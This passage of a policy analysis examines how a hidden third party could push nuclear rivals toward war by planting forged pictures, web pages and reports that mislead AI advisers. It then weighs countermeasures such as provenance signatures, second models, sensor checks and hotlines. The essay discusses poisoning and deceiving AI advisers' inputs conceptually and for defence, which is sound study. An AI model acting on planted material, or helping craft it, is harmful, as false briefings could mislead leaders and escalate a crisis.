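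Deferring to an adviser is often sensible. Suppose an officer working alone would judge 80 cases out of 100 correctly, and the adviser would judge 95 correctly. An officer who always follows the adviser makes 5 mistakes instead of 20. This makes deferring worthwhile if the adviser's mistakes fall at random. But C would look for the cases in which the adviser fails, and the officer's habit of deferring, learned from many correct answers, would then help C.

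Several other studies compare people with models without testing whether people follow the models' advice. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the teams' responses. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), Jaffer and Jones simultaneously gave a committee of people and an unmodified GPT-4 a similar crisis, involving a disabled American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait.

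In both designs, the people and the models worked separately. Broad agreement between them could still make experts more likely to defer to a model, since experts who find that it usually agrees with them have a reason to trust it when it disagrees. Testing this would require an experiment that gives experts the model's advice, including some that is wrong.

The European Leadership Network (2026) came closer to this with a workshop that simulated a nuclear crisis. Military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers received uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs, then discussed how group dynamics and machine-generated outputs had shaped their judgement under pressure. The workshop produced reflections but did not measure how often anyone accepted a false reading. There still appears to be no published experiment in which senior officials on two opposing sides receive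 the same misleading material through AI advisers.

### Would a leader listen?

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Peter W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, doubts that AI will ever decide on a nuclear strike. He argues that a system trusted with that decision would have to withstand an enemy's attempts to manipulate its inputs, which has proved very hard to achieve, and would have no nuclear wars to learn from. He also cites American law, which calls for a human in the loop, and a late 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

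Singer puts most weight on politics. Leaders usually trust their own judgement, and whether to launch nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch, and he has no wish to share it. Armed forces also have little need for AI in this decision, because nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions.

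These are strong arguments against an AI that launches missiles or one whose advice a leader follows blindly, but C needs neither. C would do better to send material that agrees with what a leader already fears, since Singer says that leaders would not follow a machine "contrary to their own judgment". VRYAN, the computer program described earlier, reinforced Soviet leaders' suspicions in this way without giving orders.

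Singer also thinks it very unlikely that a leader weighing a nuclear strike would consult an AI at all. That may be right about the final minutes, but people are already asking whether leaders consult AI in other military decisions. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed briefing about President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations.

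Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2026, Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present AI systems could help trigger such a war without escaping anyone's control. The systems could amplify the blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Slovic and Lin had earlier made a similar case about social media, which they thought encouraged fast, intuitive reactions and removed the journalists who used to check facts.

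*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) offers some experimental evidence for those blind spots. Its survey experiments asked nearly 3,000 Americans when they would support a nuclear strike. Three habits of mind raised support: judging the strike by immediate feelings, becoming numb to large numbers of deaths, and shifting views depending on what the strike was compared with. Even people opposed to nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected number of American troop deaths rose.

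That last finding matters because officials might ask an AI adviser to project casualties. If C's false material led A's adviser to predict 50,000 deaths in a conventional war instead of 5,000, the leader might look more favourably on a nuclear strike, even without reading anything about one. However, the survey asked the public about imaginary cases, and a president with advisers in the room may react differently. The experiments also did not involve AI, so although they show the weakness, they do not measure how much AI would worsen it.

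The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. Singer accepts that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misperception and shorter decision times. He notes that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including those of nuclear powers. The remaining dispute is over how much protection comes from keeping a person in charge of the launch. In the conference slides *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) asks what it means to have a human in the loop if the president learns about the crisis only from screens that GPT controls.

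### How an adviser could shape a decision it never sees

Suppose A's early-warning system reports an incoming attack. A sensible leader would combine the alarm with what seemed likely beforehand. If an alarm is R times as likely when an attack is under way as when there is none, then

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × R.

If R is 100 and A's leader thought an attack 0.1% likely before the alarm, the alarm raises that estimate to about 9%. If a week of alarming briefings, based on advisers' false readings, had already raised the estimate to 2%, the same alarm raises it to about 67%. In the example based on Schelling's reasoning, A's leader would strike first if an attack seemed more than 60% likely. The false readings would therefore have changed the leader's decision, even though the advisers had no part in the decision to launch.

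Forces that could ride out an attack would protect A here too. If they raised A's threshold to 95%, the briefings would have to persuade its leader beforehand that an attack was about 16% likely. C would find that much harder, and officials would have more reason to question such a large change.

An adviser could also mislead a leader about the benefits of striking first. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) worries that AI will make leaders overconfident, for instance by persuading them that an enemy's nuclear forces are easier to destroy than they are. In Schelling's comparison, such overconfidence lowers F, the loss A expects if it strikes first. With S still at 100, a fall in F from 60 to 40 would lower the threshold from 60% to 40%, even if A's leader feared B no more than before. Calabria adds that an AI system that makes fewer routine errors may mislead people more convincingly.

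In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) raises the related concern that AI could give commanders ready-made menus of options. A leader who rejected the AI's top recommendation might still choose from its list, and never hear about a more restrained response that it left out.

### Hours for a ship, minutes for a missile

The boarding party needed time to get into position, which gave officials time to check the report. A nuclear alarm would leave far less time. Singer puts the traditional window for verifying a nuclear attack and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut that to less than ten minutes, because sensors detect them later in their flight.

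Imagine that officials are equally likely to find an error in any minute of searching, and take six hours on average. They would still have missed it about 95% of the time after 20 minutes, but only about 2% of the time after a full day. Time pressure also affects the quality of decisions. Singer points out that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Some of the most dangerous options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in its first days, and the Americans dropped them after longer discussion.

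A false document could not set off a missile alarm by itself. Early-warning systems use their own satellites and radars, and people interpret what the sensors detect. To imitate an attack, C would have to deceive those sensors, which is a different task from misleading a language model with a forged picture or a planted web page. If an AI adviser told a leader that missiles were on their way but the radars showed nothing, the leader would have a strong reason to wait.

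That separation may narrow. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is looking for AI that can combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. If analysts gave one system both sensor readings and ordinary reports, a false report could influence how the system interpreted an ambiguous signal. The system might also lack the political context to tell whether a real launch was an attack.

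The same technology could make false alarms rarer. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other systems might compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a failed sensor. Technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms, so the benefit could be considerable. In a separate article, Lin (2025) includes using AI to strengthen human oversight among five principles for its use with nuclear weapons.

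Most decisions in a crisis fall between a boarding and a launch. Leaders may have hours or days to decide whether to disperse their missile launchers, recall sailors from leave or move aircraft to a forward base. Such orders carry less risk than a strike, so officials may accept weaker evidence for them, and radar doesn't have to confirm the threat first. These are probably the decisions C could most easily influence through an AI adviser.

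They would also be visible to the other side, so they could start the loop of mutual alarm that Schelling described. A might discover the mistake a few hours after dispersing its launchers and order them back, but by then B might have started moving its own. Finding the original error would no longer be enough to end the alarm, because each side would have true evidence that the other was preparing to fight.

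## Measures that could stop a provocation from working

C's provocation works only if all five steps succeed, so A and B need to block only one. Some measures keep false material from misleading an adviser, and others give leaders more time or a way to calm each other.

| Measure | What it prevents | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces that survive an attack | Leaders acting in a hurry | Many years and a great deal of money | Does little about smaller decisions, such as mobilising |
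| Reassurance over a direct line | Each side fearing the other | Cheap, but officials must admit confusion | The rival may not answer or believe it |
| Synchronized relaxation of alerts | Alarm outlasting the error that caused it | Temporary exposure and inspections | Neither side wants to go first |
| Tracing claims to their source | Copies of a falsehood passing as confirmation | Time, and wider access to secret sources | A single good forgery may survive |
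| Evidence from protected sensors | Forged events passing as real | Satellites and radars | Sensors do not show intentions |
| Records of provenance | Altered files passing as originals | New equipment and secure keys | Most material in a crisis has no such record |
| A second model of different lineage | One model's quirk deciding the answer | Staff time to settle disagreements | The same false source can mislead both models |
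| Warnings between rivals | Shared errors, and C staying hidden | Gives away tools and sources | May look like deception |
| A pledge of human control | A machine launching an attack by itself | Some loss of speed | The human may believe something false |

### Forces that let a leader wait

Schelling described two ways for a country to make sure it can retaliate after a surprise attack. It can detect the attack early enough to launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive, or it can protect its missiles by burying them, keeping them moving or putting them in submarines. Money spent on one is not available for the other. A country that relies on fifteen minutes' warning must choose, whenever the alarm sounds, between the risk of starting a war by mistake and the risk of losing its forces. If it has enough missiles at sea, it can wait to find out whether the attack is real.

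The rival also benefits, because if B knows that A can safely wait, B has less reason to expect a panicked strike and can be more patient itself. C's forgery, however good, then has to hold up under hours or days of checking.

Such forces are expensive, and the countries that need them most, new nuclear powers with a few missiles in known places, have the least money to build them. They also complicate disarmament. Schelling accepted that fewer weapons might mean fewer accidents, but warned that a country with too small a force would be jumpy and make its enemy jumpy too.

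Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The United States is also planning much stronger missile defences, known as Golden Dome. If these worked, a rival might doubt that the few missiles it had left after a first strike would get through, which would give it more reason to fear such a strike.

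### Calming a rival and standing down together

Schelling thought that after an accident or mischief by a third party, the two sides might not be able to establish what had happened, but they could still try to verify that neither was treating it as the start of a war. One side could tell the other that something had gone wrong and ask it to take no action until the situation was clearer. This is very useful against C, because A and B can calm down before they have identified C or even agreed that C exists.

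Words alone may not be enough, so Schelling suggested keeping observers ready to go where the host invited them and report home what they saw. He also noted that observers might help an enemy aim at the host's weapons or learn when those weapons were out of order.

Once both sides have gone on high alert, some danger remains even after they discover the forgery. Each side is safer from attack while it stays on alert, and is well placed to attack if the other relaxes first. The alert also makes accidents and misunderstandings more likely. Schelling proposed that both sides stand down together on a schedule worked out in advance, and that each accept inspections during the process that it would normally refuse.

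Suppose each side has 200 bombers ready to take off. If A stands down all of its bombers at once, B has 200 ready and A has none. If A instead stands down 20, and B and A then take turns standing down up to 40 at a time, neither side is ever more than 20 behind. This takes 11 moves. If inspectors need six hours to check each one, the process lasts nearly three days, and C can use that time to plant another false report.

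### The agreements of 1971 and 1973

The United States and the Soviet Union put some of these ideas into two agreements. The first, signed in September 1971, requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must also do so if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference, and this could create such a risk. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side must try to keep the other from misreading its actions, and may ask the other for information.

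In the earlier example, where two early-warning satellites fail within an hour of each other, this agreement would discourage the most dangerous response, in which each government hides its loss and suspects the other. But the agreement wouldn't require anyone to disclose a forged report of troop movements, because that involves no nuclear weapon or warning system.

The second agreement, signed in June 1973, is broader. If relations between the two countries appear to involve a risk of nuclear conflict, they must "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert it. The same applies if a quarrel between other countries appears to risk nuclear war between the two, which is one route a catalyst might use. But the agreement does not require either side to show its evidence, and it works only if both recognise the danger in time. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated it for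 the United States, doubted it had been worth the effort. Four months after the signing, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised its nuclear alert after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, threatened to send troops.

Neither agreement has an end date, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations. Washington and Moscow have also had a direct line since 1963, and they have centres for exchanging notifications about nuclear risks.

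India and Pakistan have a telephone line between their armies' heads of military operations, and since 2007 they have had an agreement to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The line has a mixed record. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once. In May 2025, after days of fighting that included Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, the two officers used the line to agree a ceasefire. Lines like this also fail if one side stops answering, as North Korea did with South Korea's calls in April 2023.

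The American and Chinese militaries also have a crisis hotline, but Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. In 2008 Condoleezza Rice could help calm Pakistan because the Indian foreign minister took her call. If C provoked the United States and China, a similar call might go unanswered.

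### Tracing a claim and checking it

Within one government, the easiest protection is to trace each claim to its origin. Suppose an officer thinks an attack by B is 1% likely, and that a certain kind of report is five times as likely to appear when an attack is coming as when it is not. One such report raises the officer's estimate to about 5%, and three independent reports raise it to about 56%. If the second and third merely repeat the first, the estimate should stay at about 5%, but an officer who doesn't know this will be far more alarmed than the evidence justifies. An AI adviser that summarises all three without comparing their origins will encourage this mistake.

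Forged documents describing an agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq misled several governments in this way before the 2003 invasion. Foreign intelligence reports based on the documents reached Washington from late 2001 and seemed to support one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency received copies of the documents themselves in February 2003 and established within weeks that they were forged.

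An analyst often cannot trace a claim to its source, because the agency that collected it hides the source even from colleagues. Letting more people know the source makes a leak more likely. A compromise is to give each source a code number and include it in every later report that uses the source's information. Readers and the AI adviser could then see when several reports share a source without learning who or what it is.

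A government can also refuse to act on reports alone and require evidence from sensors that C cannot reach, such as its own satellites and radars. Suppose each of two sensors detects 95% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to one quiet day in 10,000 but also cuts detection to about 90%. This check works best for a country whose missiles would survive an attack, because it can accept the lower detection rate more easily than a country that must launch at once. The check exposes invented events, but it can reinforce a misreading of real ones. If C's material makes the adviser mistake a real exercise for an invasion, the satellites will confirm that troops are moving, which will seem to support the error.

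Provenance records can reveal whether a file was altered on its way to the adviser. When a satellite or camera takes a picture, software can compute a short code from the whole file and sign that code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check whether the file is the one the device signed. The check fails if C changes even one pixel, so it would expose the subtle alterations that mislead image models but not people.

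But a valid signature shows only which device produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. C could photograph a dummy launcher with an untampered camera, or steal a signing key. Most of the material that arrives in a crisis, such as telephone videos, leaked letters and intercepted messages, will have no signature. A government that ignored everything unsigned would miss many true warnings.

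### Why a second model may add little

If C's material exploits a quirk in one model, a model with a different lineage may well expose it. If the second model fails on only 10% of the inputs that fooled the first, using it as a check would expose nine out of ten of C's successes.

A good forgery is a different problem because it does not depend on which model is used. If each model accepts such a forgery 80% of the time, the second will reject only one in five of the forgeries the first accepted, even if their errors are independent. It will probably reject fewer, because the same false details are likely to mislead both. An officer might even feel safer because two models agree, but both have examined the same picture. Their agreement is evidence that the picture looks convincing, and only weak evidence that launchers are really there.

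The second model helps more if it gets different evidence. Staff could withhold the suspect picture and the first model's conclusion, then ask the second model to assess the government's own sensor data. If the two models still agree, the officer has some evidence about B.

This takes time, and models also disagree about genuine reports. If two models disagreed about 15% of genuine reports and a command received 200 a day, the staff would have to settle 30 disagreements a day even if C did nothing. In a crisis, the staff might start ignoring the disagreements. Buying models from different companies also gives less variety than it appears to, since models from different families share many of their errors.

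### Whether to warn the other side

Suppose A's testers discover that Model P, the open model that both states' advisers are derived from, tends to mistake a certain kind of naval exercise for preparations to attack. A has a selfish reason to tell B about the weakness so that B can fix it, because B may strike A if B's adviser makes this mistake about A's ships.

The warning also reveals to B that A has studied P closely and may well use it, and B or its friends could then look for other weaknesses in the same model. If A warns B about a particular planted document, B learns which sources A reads. Some of A's officers may prefer to keep the weakness secret so that they can use it to deceive B in a war.

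A can hide its choice of adviser by testing a dozen models and reporting what it finds in all of them. This costs more, but B learns only that A's adviser might be one of the twelve. A could also pass the finding to the model's developer or to outside researchers, who would publish it under their own names, but C can read what they publish too. The developer of a closed model can correct it for every customer, while each user of an open model has to correct its own copy, and a military may need weeks to approve a change. It would therefore be safer to warn B privately before publishing.

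B then has to decide whether to believe the warning, since A might be trying to make B switch off a reliable adviser just before an attack. If the warning is about a weakness in a model, B can check it without trusting A by running A's test on its own copy of the model.

A warning about forged evidence is harder to check. If C circulates a picture of A's launchers leaving their base, A will say the picture is false, but A would say the same if it had really moved them. The denial alone should therefore not change B's estimate of the chance that A is preparing an attack. Suppose that estimate is 10%, and A sends proof with its denial, such as the older photograph from which C made the forgery. If A could produce equally convincing proof 60% of the time when innocent but only 10% of the time when preparing an attack, B's estimate should fall to about 2%. An invitation to send observers to the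 base would be better evidence still, though A would have to let B see where its launchers were.

Timing also affects how B will take the warning. In a quiet month, A has no obvious attack to conceal, and B has time to repeat A's tests. The two states could use that month to agree on what a warning should contain and who would receive it.

C may send false warnings of its own. It could forge a message from A telling B that a true report was fake, which could delay B's response or make A look guilty when B discovered the forgery. Calling back to check a warning protects against this. It worked in Delhi in 2008, when officials offered to ring the caller back instead of putting the call through. A more lasting problem is that once both governments accept that planted material is common, either can dismiss true evidence of its own conduct as the work of an outsider.

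Despite these difficulties, a double-sided provocation gives the rivals an unusual reason to share evidence, because C has left material in both countries. If A and B exchange copies and find the same wording, server or trick, each learns that somebody has targeted the other too. This would undermine both the alarm and C's disguise.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have no agreement that requires such warnings, but they have begun to build channels that could carry them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

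Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and announced new channels for consultation. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists called the promise of these channels uncertain. News of a planned official dialogue on AI followed in July. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the AI race. A government that tells a rival about a weakness in its own AI advisers might expect a similar reaction.

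Two participants in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University published more detailed proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that a government whose AI system did something alarming could call to say that nobody had ordered it or that the cause was not yet known. AsiaOne reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

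Later that month, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue by November. Their militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said the Chinese statement gave few details. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

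Lonergan regards these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that make rivals more transparent to each other but have no enforcement or verification. They may still help against C, since both sides would lose from a war that neither wanted and so have some reason to use the channel honestly. But the channel only helps if somebody answers it, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives.

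By mid-November, disagreements within the American administration were slowing the talks on the military memorandum, according to South China Morning Post sources cited in a Russian article on the plan (Tserkovny, 2026). No public report appears to confirm that the two sides have since signed it or that the AI channel is working. It is also unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place as a separate meeting.

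Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

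The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but mentions no rule about military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

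### Human control with false information

Even a strict promise of human control would do little to stop C's plan. The promise prevents a machine from launching an attack by itself, but C wants a person to order one after reading something false. In the case of the Chinese ship, people both planned the boarding and called it off, so the operation would have satisfied the rule as Bessent described it.

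Jiang wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words for very different amounts of machine autonomy. A definition designed with C in mind would also cover what the human knows. It might require that the person giving the order can see the original evidence, knows which findings came from an AI system, and has a minimum time to question those findings before giving any order that the other side would notice. Each country could adopt such a rule without revealing which models it uses.

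If rival states agreed on rules for examining AI briefings, including a minimum time, neither could easily check that the other was following them. Commanders would be most likely to drop the minimum time in a crisis, because a leader who has ten minutes to respond to a missile alarm cannot spend an hour examining the briefing that made the alarm believable.
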